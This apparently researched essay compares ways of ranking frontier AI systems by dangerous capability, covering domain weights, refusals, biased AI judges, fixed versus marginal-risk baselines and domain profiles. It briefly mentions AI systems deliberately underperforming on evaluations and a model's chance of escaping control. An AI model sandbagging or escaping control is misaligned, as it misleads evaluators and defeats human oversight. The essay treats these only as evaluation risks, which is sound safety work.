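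The evaluators should then compare their rankings one domain at a time. If they started from the same raw scores, they should agree on the order within biology and within cyber offence, unless one of them clipped the scores. If they disagree within a domain, they probably used different questions, model versions or token budgets. For instance, the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in cyber offence depended on the test. Changing the domain weights can't resolve such a disagreement, so the evaluators have to give both systems the same test under the same conditions.

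Refusals can also create a disagreement. Suppose B scored 30% in biology because it solved 30 of 100 questions and refused 40. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, leaves refused runs out of its pass rates. That method would raise B's score to 50%, which would put B ahead of A in both domains and remove the disagreement. But the method also has a bias, because a system may refuse the hardest questions most often. Without refusals, B could have scored anywhere from 30%, if it failed all 40 of those questions, to 70%, if it solved them all.

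Refusal rates differ enough between models for this to matter. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some refusals may not come from the model itself. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same policy code, which the researchers attribute to the company's service rather than to the models. When the researchers varied the general instructions at the start of a conversation for five models, refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three.

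A developer can avoid most of this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, but outsiders seldom have access to one. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, worked around the problem by using multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the four models they tested almost never refused. That may no longer work, since Kimi-K2-Thinking's 93% "safety rate" on questions from the same benchmark suggests that some newer models do refuse them. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than refusal, because the system gives a wrong answer instead of none.

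Saturation can hide a disagreement as well as cause one. Suppose an easier cyber test gave A 97% and B 99%. B's lead would shrink from 24 points to 2, and A would rank first by both raw means and expert ratios. The two rules would agree only because the test could no longer measure B's advantage. A test so hard that both systems score near zero has the same effect.

### The weight at which two systems change places

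If the disagreement survives these checks, it comes from the weights. Let *w* be biology's share of the total weight. A scores 14 points more than B in biology and 24 points less in cyber offence, so A ranks above B when

*14w > 24(1 − w)*

This is true when *w* is more than 24/38, or about 63%. Raw means give biology 50% of the weight. Dividing by the experts' scores gives it 78%. The two rules disagree about A and B because these figures fall on opposite sides of 63%. The same calculation for system C gives the full set of orders:

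| Biology's share of the weight | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 58% | B, C, A |
| 58% to 63% | C, B, A |
| 63% to 71% | C, A, B |
| Above 71% | A, C, B |

The 50% weight comes from treating a percentage point as equal in both domains, and the 78% weight comes from how badly the experts did on the biology test, so neither is based on an estimate of harm. At a 63% weight on biology, one point in biology counts for as much as 1.7 points in cyber offence. The evaluators' underlying disagreement is therefore about whether a point in biology adds more or less than 1.7 times the expected harm of a point in cyber offence.

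That question is easier than estimating the total harm in either domain, and a rough answer may be enough. If analysts agreed only that the ratio was between 3 and 20, A would rank first throughout that range. If their range was 1 to 5, any of the three systems could come first, and the evaluators should say so. These rankings assume that harm rises evenly with test scores, which it may not.

Industries that measure danger in one unit don't have to choose weights like these. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of American rocket launches, which once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them. The limits were already comparable, so nobody had to decide how much toxic release should count as equal to a given amount of debris.

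### The case for fixed standards

Supporters of absolute scoring argue that the harm a system can do doesn't depend on how other systems score. If a system guides a novice through making a pathogen, the people who catch the disease suffer the same harm whether or not other systems could have given the same help.

They also argue that a moving baseline can hide a rise in danger common to all systems. If every system's biology score doubles in a year and the baseline is the average of those systems, each system's ratio to the baseline stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for a gradual version of this, in which small increases add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same objection to baselines that include the most dangerous models already available.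 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that companies may develop a false sense of safety when they also compare themselves with one another.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, has become an accepted way to justify unacceptable risks. As an extreme example of how that could happen, suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if any one of them stopped, so each could truthfully say that it adds only about 3 percentage points.

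Critics object especially to baselines that include competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Microsoft for making its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* takes a middle position, accepting comparison with standard tools such as web search but not with every available model, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards.

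These objections are to moving baselines and have little force against a fixed one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in June 2025 Anthropic was using a fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before safeguards, which avoids risk creep while still measuring what a model adds.

Defenders of baselines reply that danger depends on more than the model. *CENTRY* (2026) notes that the expected harm from a system can change with deployment conditions even if the model stays the same. A fixed standard can't reflect better defences or new kinds of attacker. The Forum also objects on commercial grounds that a company that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and may not be able to keep to it unless the whole industry does. That explains why companies want flexibility, but it has no bearing on which system is more dangerous.

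A more serious reply is that existing fixed thresholds aren't firmly tied to harm either. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking capabilities to them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies set capability thresholds without estimating risk, the thresholds may correspond to different levels of risk in different domains, so that too much safety work goes into one domain and too little into another. Ranking systems by the thresholds they cross could then treat unequal risks as equal.

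The choice of cut-off can also determine which models count as dangerous. Bowen and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the hazardous chemistry questions correctly, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the four models would count as dangerous with a cut-off of 60%, and none would with a cut-off of 80%.

### The case for baselines

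The main argument for baselines is that the same raw score means different things on tests of different difficulty. A plain mean gives a system more credit for scoring 60% on a test where experts score 80% than for scoring 44% on a test where experts score 22%, even though the second result is twice the expert score and the first is below it.

Defenders of baselines also argue that a system adds risk only by adding ability, so it changes nothing for an attacker if a search engine already provides the same help. Under their frameworks in 2025, Microsoft considered what a model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, and Amazon considered whether a model provides "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, analysts first estimate the risk of an attack without language models, using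 historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimate how much the models add.

Differences are also easier to measure than totals. Williams and colleagues criticise competitor baselines but accept this point, because catastrophes are too rare to give reliable absolute probabilities. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows the right answers needed to score either one, because outcomes arrive late or the data are incomplete, but the organisation can still compare the two.

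Supporters of absolute scoring reply that a model can beat experts on a test without enabling harm. Virologists would find a quiz on obscure but harmless facts about viruses hard, so dividing a model's score by theirs would give the quiz a large weight. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that experts can misidentify the bottleneck that holds attackers back, and that attackers may get past it by combining two models that were tested separately.

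Some dangers have no natural baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes an exception for loss of control over AI, since that risk doesn't exist without AI. An evaluator could still compare a system's skills with those of human experts, but that wouldn't show how much risk the system had added.

The claim that a duplicate model adds no risk also depends on conditions that may not hold. Williams and colleagues list three for misuse: attackers must already know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The researchers call the first two questionable and the third unlikely. The claim looks even weaker for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second one like it could roughly double the total risk.

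Raw percentages from different tests aren't comparable, as defenders of baselines argue. Dividing them by experts' scores gives a common scale, but it measures difficulty rather than harm. The most defensible measure would be the harm a system adds over a fixed baseline without modern AI, but so far there are only rough estimates of this for some domains. Until better estimates exist, an evaluator who must combine domains should report how the systems rank under a range of domain weights.

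### Matching the rule to the decision

A company deciding whether one system requires safeguards needs a threshold rather than a ranking. The threshold should be set in advance, with some allowance for error and for progress between tests. Companies' frameworks differ in how large an allowance they leave (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using the amount of computing power used in training as a first filter, and measured capabilities as the trigger for safeguards. Estimates of risk should help to set the capability thresholds, but they are still too unreliable to be the only basis for the decision.

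Comparing a model with others can save work at the start. In the Frontier Model Forum's outline, this comparison is usually enough to clear a model well behind the frontier. If it isn't, the developer tests for particular skills that would remove a bottleneck. If no bottleneck remains, the developer simulates much of an attack, with and without the model's help. Each step takes more resources than the last and relies less on assumptions about what holds attackers back.

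The company should also keep its results from before and after safeguards separate, as Bowen and colleagues recommend. In their tests, o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on knowledge of hazardous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. The sample was only 39 dangerous requests, but the gap is large. A ranking by capability would hide this difference by placing the two models level. If their scores were unacceptably high, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, whereas OpenAI's priority for o1 would be to prevent theft of the model and tampering with its safeguards.

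A regulator deciding which systems to inspect first needs a ranking, though perhaps only of the top few. In the invented example, C is in the top two whatever weight biology has, so a regulator with time for two general inspections could include C without deciding how much biology matters.

But C isn't the strongest system in either domain. If the regulator has separate teams for biology and cyber offence, it would do better to send the biologists to A and the cyber specialists to B, which requires no weights. The combined ranking is useful only if each inspection covers every domain and the regulator cares about a system's total across domains.

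An evaluator needs fixed tests or a frozen baseline to find out whether danger is rising over time. A ranking can't show this because some system is always first, and scores relative to the best current models can't show it because those models are changing too. When an evaluator has to replace old questions, they must keep some of them so that the new scores can be compared with the old ones. Jin and colleagues plan to do this with FUSE, but they have tried it only on synthetic data.

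Better techniques for using a model can also look like a rise in the ability of new models. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better prompts or tools may make a capability accessible only months after a model's release. An evaluator can separate the two effects by retesting an old model with the new techniques. Even then, the best score shows only part of the trend, because total danger also depends on how many capable systems are in use and how well their developers protect them.

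### Why a biased measure can rank well and misjudge a threshold

Suppose two systems deserve danger scores of 40 and 50, and a regulator takes action at 60. An AI judge adds 20 points to every score, so the systems get 60 and 70. Their order is correct, but both now reach a threshold that neither should have reached. For any two systems,

*measured gap = true gap + (bias for the first − bias for the second)*

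If a scoring bias is the same for two systems, it cancels out when a regulator compares them, but not when the regulator compares one system with a fixed number. For this reason, Jin and colleagues use their overgenerous AI judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

A bias that differs between systems is worse for a ranking than one that is the same for all of them. If the judge adds 20 points to a system that should score 40 and 5 points to one that should score 50, the weaker system ranks higher, at 60 to 55. Refusals cause this kind of bias when they lower some systems' capability scores but not others'.

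Evaluators can try to correct the scores. Jin and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the judge's severity scores into the experts' scores. The correction lowered the twelve models' average scores from 69–78 to 51.5–56, and the new order had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the old one. But the experts had scored only 50 answers, which is little evidence for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

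A human baseline can also remove a constant bias if the same judge marks the people and the AI systems. Suppose the judge adds 20 points to every score. A system that deserves 40 gets 60, and experts who deserve 20 get 40. The difference is still 20 points, so a threshold based on the difference would still classify the system correctly. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, so a threshold based on the ratio might misclassify it. Subtracting the baseline removes the bias only if the judge is equally generous to people and AI systems, and Jin and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour their own writing.

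### Publishing a profile instead of a ranking

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by publishing each system's results separately for each domain. Jin and colleagues do something similar in FUSE, although their profile separates stages of misuse as well as subjects. It lists knowledge, defence, the share of answers withheld and the severity of the answers given. Jin and colleagues say that adding these up would be meaningless because they are in different units.

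A profile can show differences that a combined score hides. GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same expected harm in FUSE, at 69.6 and 69.0, but GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every hazardous question, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers and gave more severe ones otherwise. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.0 for defence in biology but only 82.0 in chemistry, so a regulator worried about chemical weapons would want to see the chemistry score separately.

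The disadvantage of a profile is that it doesn't settle what a decision-maker should do first. An official with time for one inspection still has to choose between A and B by privately weighing biology against cyber offence, perhaps without noticing. Two officials could read the same profile, choose different systems and leave no record of why. Developers could also quote the result from whichever domain makes their system look safest.

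Comparing profiles also makes it more likely that an evaluator will mistake chance variation for a real difference. If two equally capable systems take independent tests in ten domains, and the evaluator checks each domain at the usual 5% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, there is about a 40% chance that at least one difference will look significant.

An evaluator can provide much of what a ranking offers by publishing the weights at which the order changes, as in the table for A, B and C. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar approach from climate planning, called robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of one forecast. It also says that such techniques are largely untested for frontier AI. With three domains, the evaluator would have two weights to vary and would need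 a map instead of a table. With more than three, it would be simpler to report how often each system comes first across the weights analysts consider plausible.
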